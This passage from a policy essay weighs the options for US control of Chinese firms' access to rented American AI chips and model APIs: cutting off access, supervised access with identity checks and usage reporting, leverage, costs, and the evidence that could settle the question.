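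More orders will not immediately produce more or better chips, though. Feith cited estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach seventeen times by 2027. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects growth in its AI cloud business to slow from 53% to between 30% and 45%, and that he may scale back a plan for 20 gigawatts of data centres until Alibaba's own chips are ready.

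Wu was more optimistic about the longer term. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that he told investors domestic computing power was "developing faster than we expected". Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips and plans to mass-produce two newer designs, the V900 and J900, in 2027, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). But Wu has reason to sound optimistic, since he wants to sell chips and reassure investors, and starting to train a model on these chips doesn't show that they are fast or plentiful enough to finish it well.

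Alibaba's chips are also evidence against the view that renting keeps Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. Alibaba presented the V900, a rival to Nvidia's chips, in September 2026, two months before the rule, so it had designed the V900 while it could still rent Nvidia's chips. Renting may have made the project less urgent.

Cutting off access therefore probably slows Chinese developers for a year or two and leaves Chinese chipmakers with more customers afterwards. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on how soon one expects AI to become decisive for military or economic power. Those who think the next two years matter most should favour cutting off access now, but a competition lasting decades would give more reason to worry about helping Huawei and Alibaba find customers.

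### The case for supervised access

The fullest argument for supervision is *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a comment that the researchers Lennart Heim and Janet Egan sent to BIS in December 2023. It compares what a government can control after a chip is sold with what it can control while a chip is rented out. Once an exporter has shipped a chip, it cannot see who is using it or for what, and it cannot switch the chip off. A cloud provider can check a customer's identity, measure how much computing the customer uses and end the customer's access at any time.

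Heim and Egan proposed a system focused on the largest users. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, and they would use those records to detect when a customer reached 50% and then 80% of a threshold, initially 10²⁶ training operations. The customer would have to pass identity checks before going further. Companies on the Entity List could not cross the threshold, but other Chinese companies could.

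Providers would also tell the Commerce Department every six months how much computing power below the threshold they were supplying to each region. A sudden rise in China might mean that developers were splitting up large training runs. Providers could find customers who spread their work over several companies by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies discover which customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. The November rule does not address this kind of splitting.

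Heim and Egan advised against barring whole countries at that stage. They thought a ban would cost American providers business, push China towards self-sufficiency and deprive the US government of intelligence and bargaining power, to prevent a danger that models did not yet pose. The government could tighten the rules quickly if that changed. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that also commented on the 2024 proposal, took a similar view in its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*. It judged that few Chinese companies were likely to want American cloud services while the gap between Chinese and foreign computing power remained fairly small.

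The case for restriction is stronger than it was in 2023, by Heim and Egan's own tests. They wrote that tougher controls could be justified if significant risks were discovered or if AI developers shifted to less regulated clouds. The Commerce Department has since thought Anthropic's Mythos 5 dangerous enough to restrict, and Nscale and Megaspeed have won large Chinese customers. Heim stressed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the AI Diffusion Rule, that a company can build a data centre anywhere and use it remotely. Chinese companies have signed leases worth billions of dollars, and the gap in computing power is no longer small. Heim and Egan also expected US officials to learn about dangerous abilities early through the safety-test reports that Order 14110 required, but President Trump revoked that order.

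### Why supervision has not worked so far

Allowing cloud rentals does not by itself give the government any information about them. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The public learned of this only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. That article, by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, calls for identity checks to enforce restrictions. A ChinaTalk article argued that the government should be able to see into cloud providers' operations even if it does not obstruct them.

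American intelligence agencies may already know more about foreign customers' cloud use than the public does, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. But Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres outside the US to avoid this surveillance. If so, the customers with the most to hide are the least likely to use a cloud that American agencies can search, and rentals in Malaysia or Norway may have produced little intelligence.

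A second weakness is that the customer keeps the models it trains. A provider can cut off a company's access to chips during a training run, but if it acts a week after the run ends, the weights may already be in China. Supervision therefore works only if it reveals a dangerous project while the project is still under way, and if officials are willing to stop it on incomplete evidence.

Supporters of supervision can reply that cutting off access will send more customers to smugglers, whose chips nobody can monitor or switch off. This risk is serious, but smugglers brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China while renting was legal, so legal rentals did not satisfy the demand. Rentals may have kept smuggling from growing larger, but nobody has measured whether they did.

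BIS could try supervision on a small scale through licences under the November rule. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains that BIS can attach limits on cloud use to a chip licence, and that checking those limits would mean verifying how customers use the chips. For example, BIS could let Nscale rent its planned Indonesian cluster to Tencent if Nscale kept access logs, reported large training runs and admitted inspectors. BIS would get information it has never had, and Tencent could still use the chips. BIS could manage this for a few dozen large clusters, but probably not for thousands of customers. Tan notes that government auditors have found BIS already overstretched by hardware exports.

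### Whether to save the threat for later

Another argument for allowing rentals is that a government can threaten to cut them off only while they continue. According to Tan, Washington can use cloud controls only once. Using them now would bring a modest delay but give up a way to respond quickly if Chinese AI becomes more dangerous.

The opposing view is that the threat of a cut-off loses value with time, because a cut-off will hurt less as Alibaba and Huawei make better chips. Closing the rental market might also make Chinese companies more eager for licences for physical chips, which would give American negotiators something more valuable to offer. In 2025 the United States suspended newly expanded export controls partly in exchange for access to Chinese rare earths.

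That episode also shows how hard it is to use the threat of a cutoff. When BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China answered with sweeping controls on rare-earth exports, and both governments then backed down. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. Waiting to cut off rentals makes more sense if Washington would do it in a crisis despite the risk of retaliation; otherwise, keeping them open preserves little leverage.

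### Where barred customers can go

Customers could have avoided the 2024 proposal by moving to a foreign cloud, as Feldgoise and Dohmen warned. The November rule is much harder to avoid this way because it applies to American chips no matter who operates them. A Chinese company that leaves Oracle for a British or Japanese cloud faces the same threshold.

Foreign cloud providers had enough capacity to undermine a rule that covered only American ones, even though their share of the world's AI computing power was small. American companies own much of that computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google's own chips alone equal almost 4 million H100s, more than ChinaTalk's figure for all of China. But a customer that wants to leave an American provider needs only enough capacity for its own work. Tencent's deal with the Japanese provider Datasection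 was worth $1.2 billion, according to Tan.

Whatever export rules US allies Britain, Norway and Japan had, Nscale could rent chips in Norway to ByteDance, and Datasection could rent chips to Tencent. Heim and Egan recommended negotiating common identity checks with Britain, Japan, the European Union, Singapore and other places with large data centres. Common checks would still help under the November rule, because BIS has trouble obtaining records from companies abroad.

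Supervision could meet more resistance in Europe than cutting off access would. France's security label for cloud services, SecNumCloud, in effect excludes American providers because French officials fear that US authorities could demand those providers' customer data. ITIF expects that requiring providers to report customers' AI work to Washington would strengthen such policies. A German manufacturer with no connection to China might then leave an American cloud to avoid explaining its training runs to the US government. Refusing to serve Chinese companies would give that manufacturer less reason to leave, provided the manufacturer did not have to prove its own identity.

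Chinese companies can also move their work to data centres in the United States, which the November rule probably does not cover. Unless the government required reports on those customers, the move would defeat the purpose of cutting off access and give the government little of the benefit of supervising it.

Data centres in Southeast Asia might eventually buy Chinese chips instead of accepting American conditions. Chinese suppliers currently have very few AI chips to export, but the risk will grow if they produce more, because some of the region's data centres have five- to seven-year contracts with Chinese customers and strong reasons to keep them.

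### What the restrictions cost

Identity checks are cheap compared with the business at stake. BIS's highest estimate of the 2024 proposal's cost is $172 million a year across the industry, about an eighth of what Tencent reportedly pays Oracle annually.

Cutting off access costs more than supervising it. If Chinese companies rented 670,000 H100s all year, they would pay about $9 billion at the $1.60 an hour implied by Tencent's lease, or $16 billion at the standard rate of about $2.80. These figures give a rough upper limit on the annual loss. Much of the money would go to foreign operators, and an operator that loses a Chinese customer can rent the same chips to someone else. It may have trouble doing so quickly if it built a data centre for one customer in a place where nobody else needs one.

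Nvidia says export controls in general have made it forfeit the world's second-largest commercial market to foreign competitors, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. Nvidia has an obvious interest, but the recent shift in Chinese budgets supports its claim about competitors. Supporters of cutting off access answer that the United States should also consider what its AI developers would lose if Chinese rivals trained better models on rented American chips.

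Broad identity checks would burden ordinary users. ITIF points out that a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking Americans to prove that they are not. Staff would have to examine identity documents from many countries, and hackers would try to steal the stored copies. These are good reasons not to check every small account, but they hardly apply to someone leasing several hundred advanced chips, who already has to negotiate a contract.

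### Why model APIs call for a different answer

Supervision suits model APIs much better than rented chips. Because an API provider processes every prompt, it can refuse a request for help with a cyberattack and then answer a question about a spreadsheet.

An API gives its users a model's abilities immediately. Someone with access to a model that can break into computer networks does not need to spend months training their own on a large cluster. Limits on computing power are a poor way to control APIs, because one short answer from the most capable model could do more harm than millions of answers from a weak one. The provider or the government has to judge the model and the request instead.

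Cutting off a country's access to US models through APIs achieves less than cutting off its access to cloud computing, because users there can switch to another model the same day. Chinese companies publish many models that anyone can download. Caixin Global, citing the brokerage CITIC Securities, reports that weekly use of OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, grew seven- to eightfold in the year to April 2026, largely because of Chinese models. China's chip shortage limits how many of these users Chinese providers can serve well, but foreign companies can run the published models on their own machines.

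Anthropic's experience with Alibaba and Moonshot also suggests that barring customers by nationality does little without monitoring. The ban may have made monitoring harder by driving the laboratories to resellers that hid their names. Lifting the ban would not solve the problem, though, because a laboratory that wanted more answers than its own account allowed could still use false accounts.

A reasonable policy would restrict the few most dangerous models to vetted organisations, wherever they are based, and supervise use of the rest. Anthropic already restricts Mythos this way. Unlike the June 2026 order, such a policy would not shut out every customer in friendly countries.

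### Evidence that could change the balance

Alibaba's next Qwen model will be an early test of cutting off access. If Alibaba trains it on its own chips and it comes close to the best American models, cutting off rentals will have given up revenue and possible intelligence for little delay. The same will be true if the V900 and J900 reach mass production on time and in large numbers. If both are delayed and Tencent's next model is late, the case for cutting off access will be stronger.

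These results will be hard to interpret, because distillation, smuggling and licensed H200 sales also affect how fast Chinese laboratories advance. Comparing the laboratories would help. If those that rented the most computing power fall behind those that relied on chips in China, the rule is probably the reason.

The case for supervision depends more on what BIS does with its first licences. It would be stronger if officials learned of a worrying training run from operators' reports early enough to stop it, and weaker if the reports were vague or if officials received a clear warning and did nothing for fear of retaliation. A rise in smuggling after February 2027 would weaken the case for denial, as would large orders for Huawei chips from data centres in Malaysia or Brazil.
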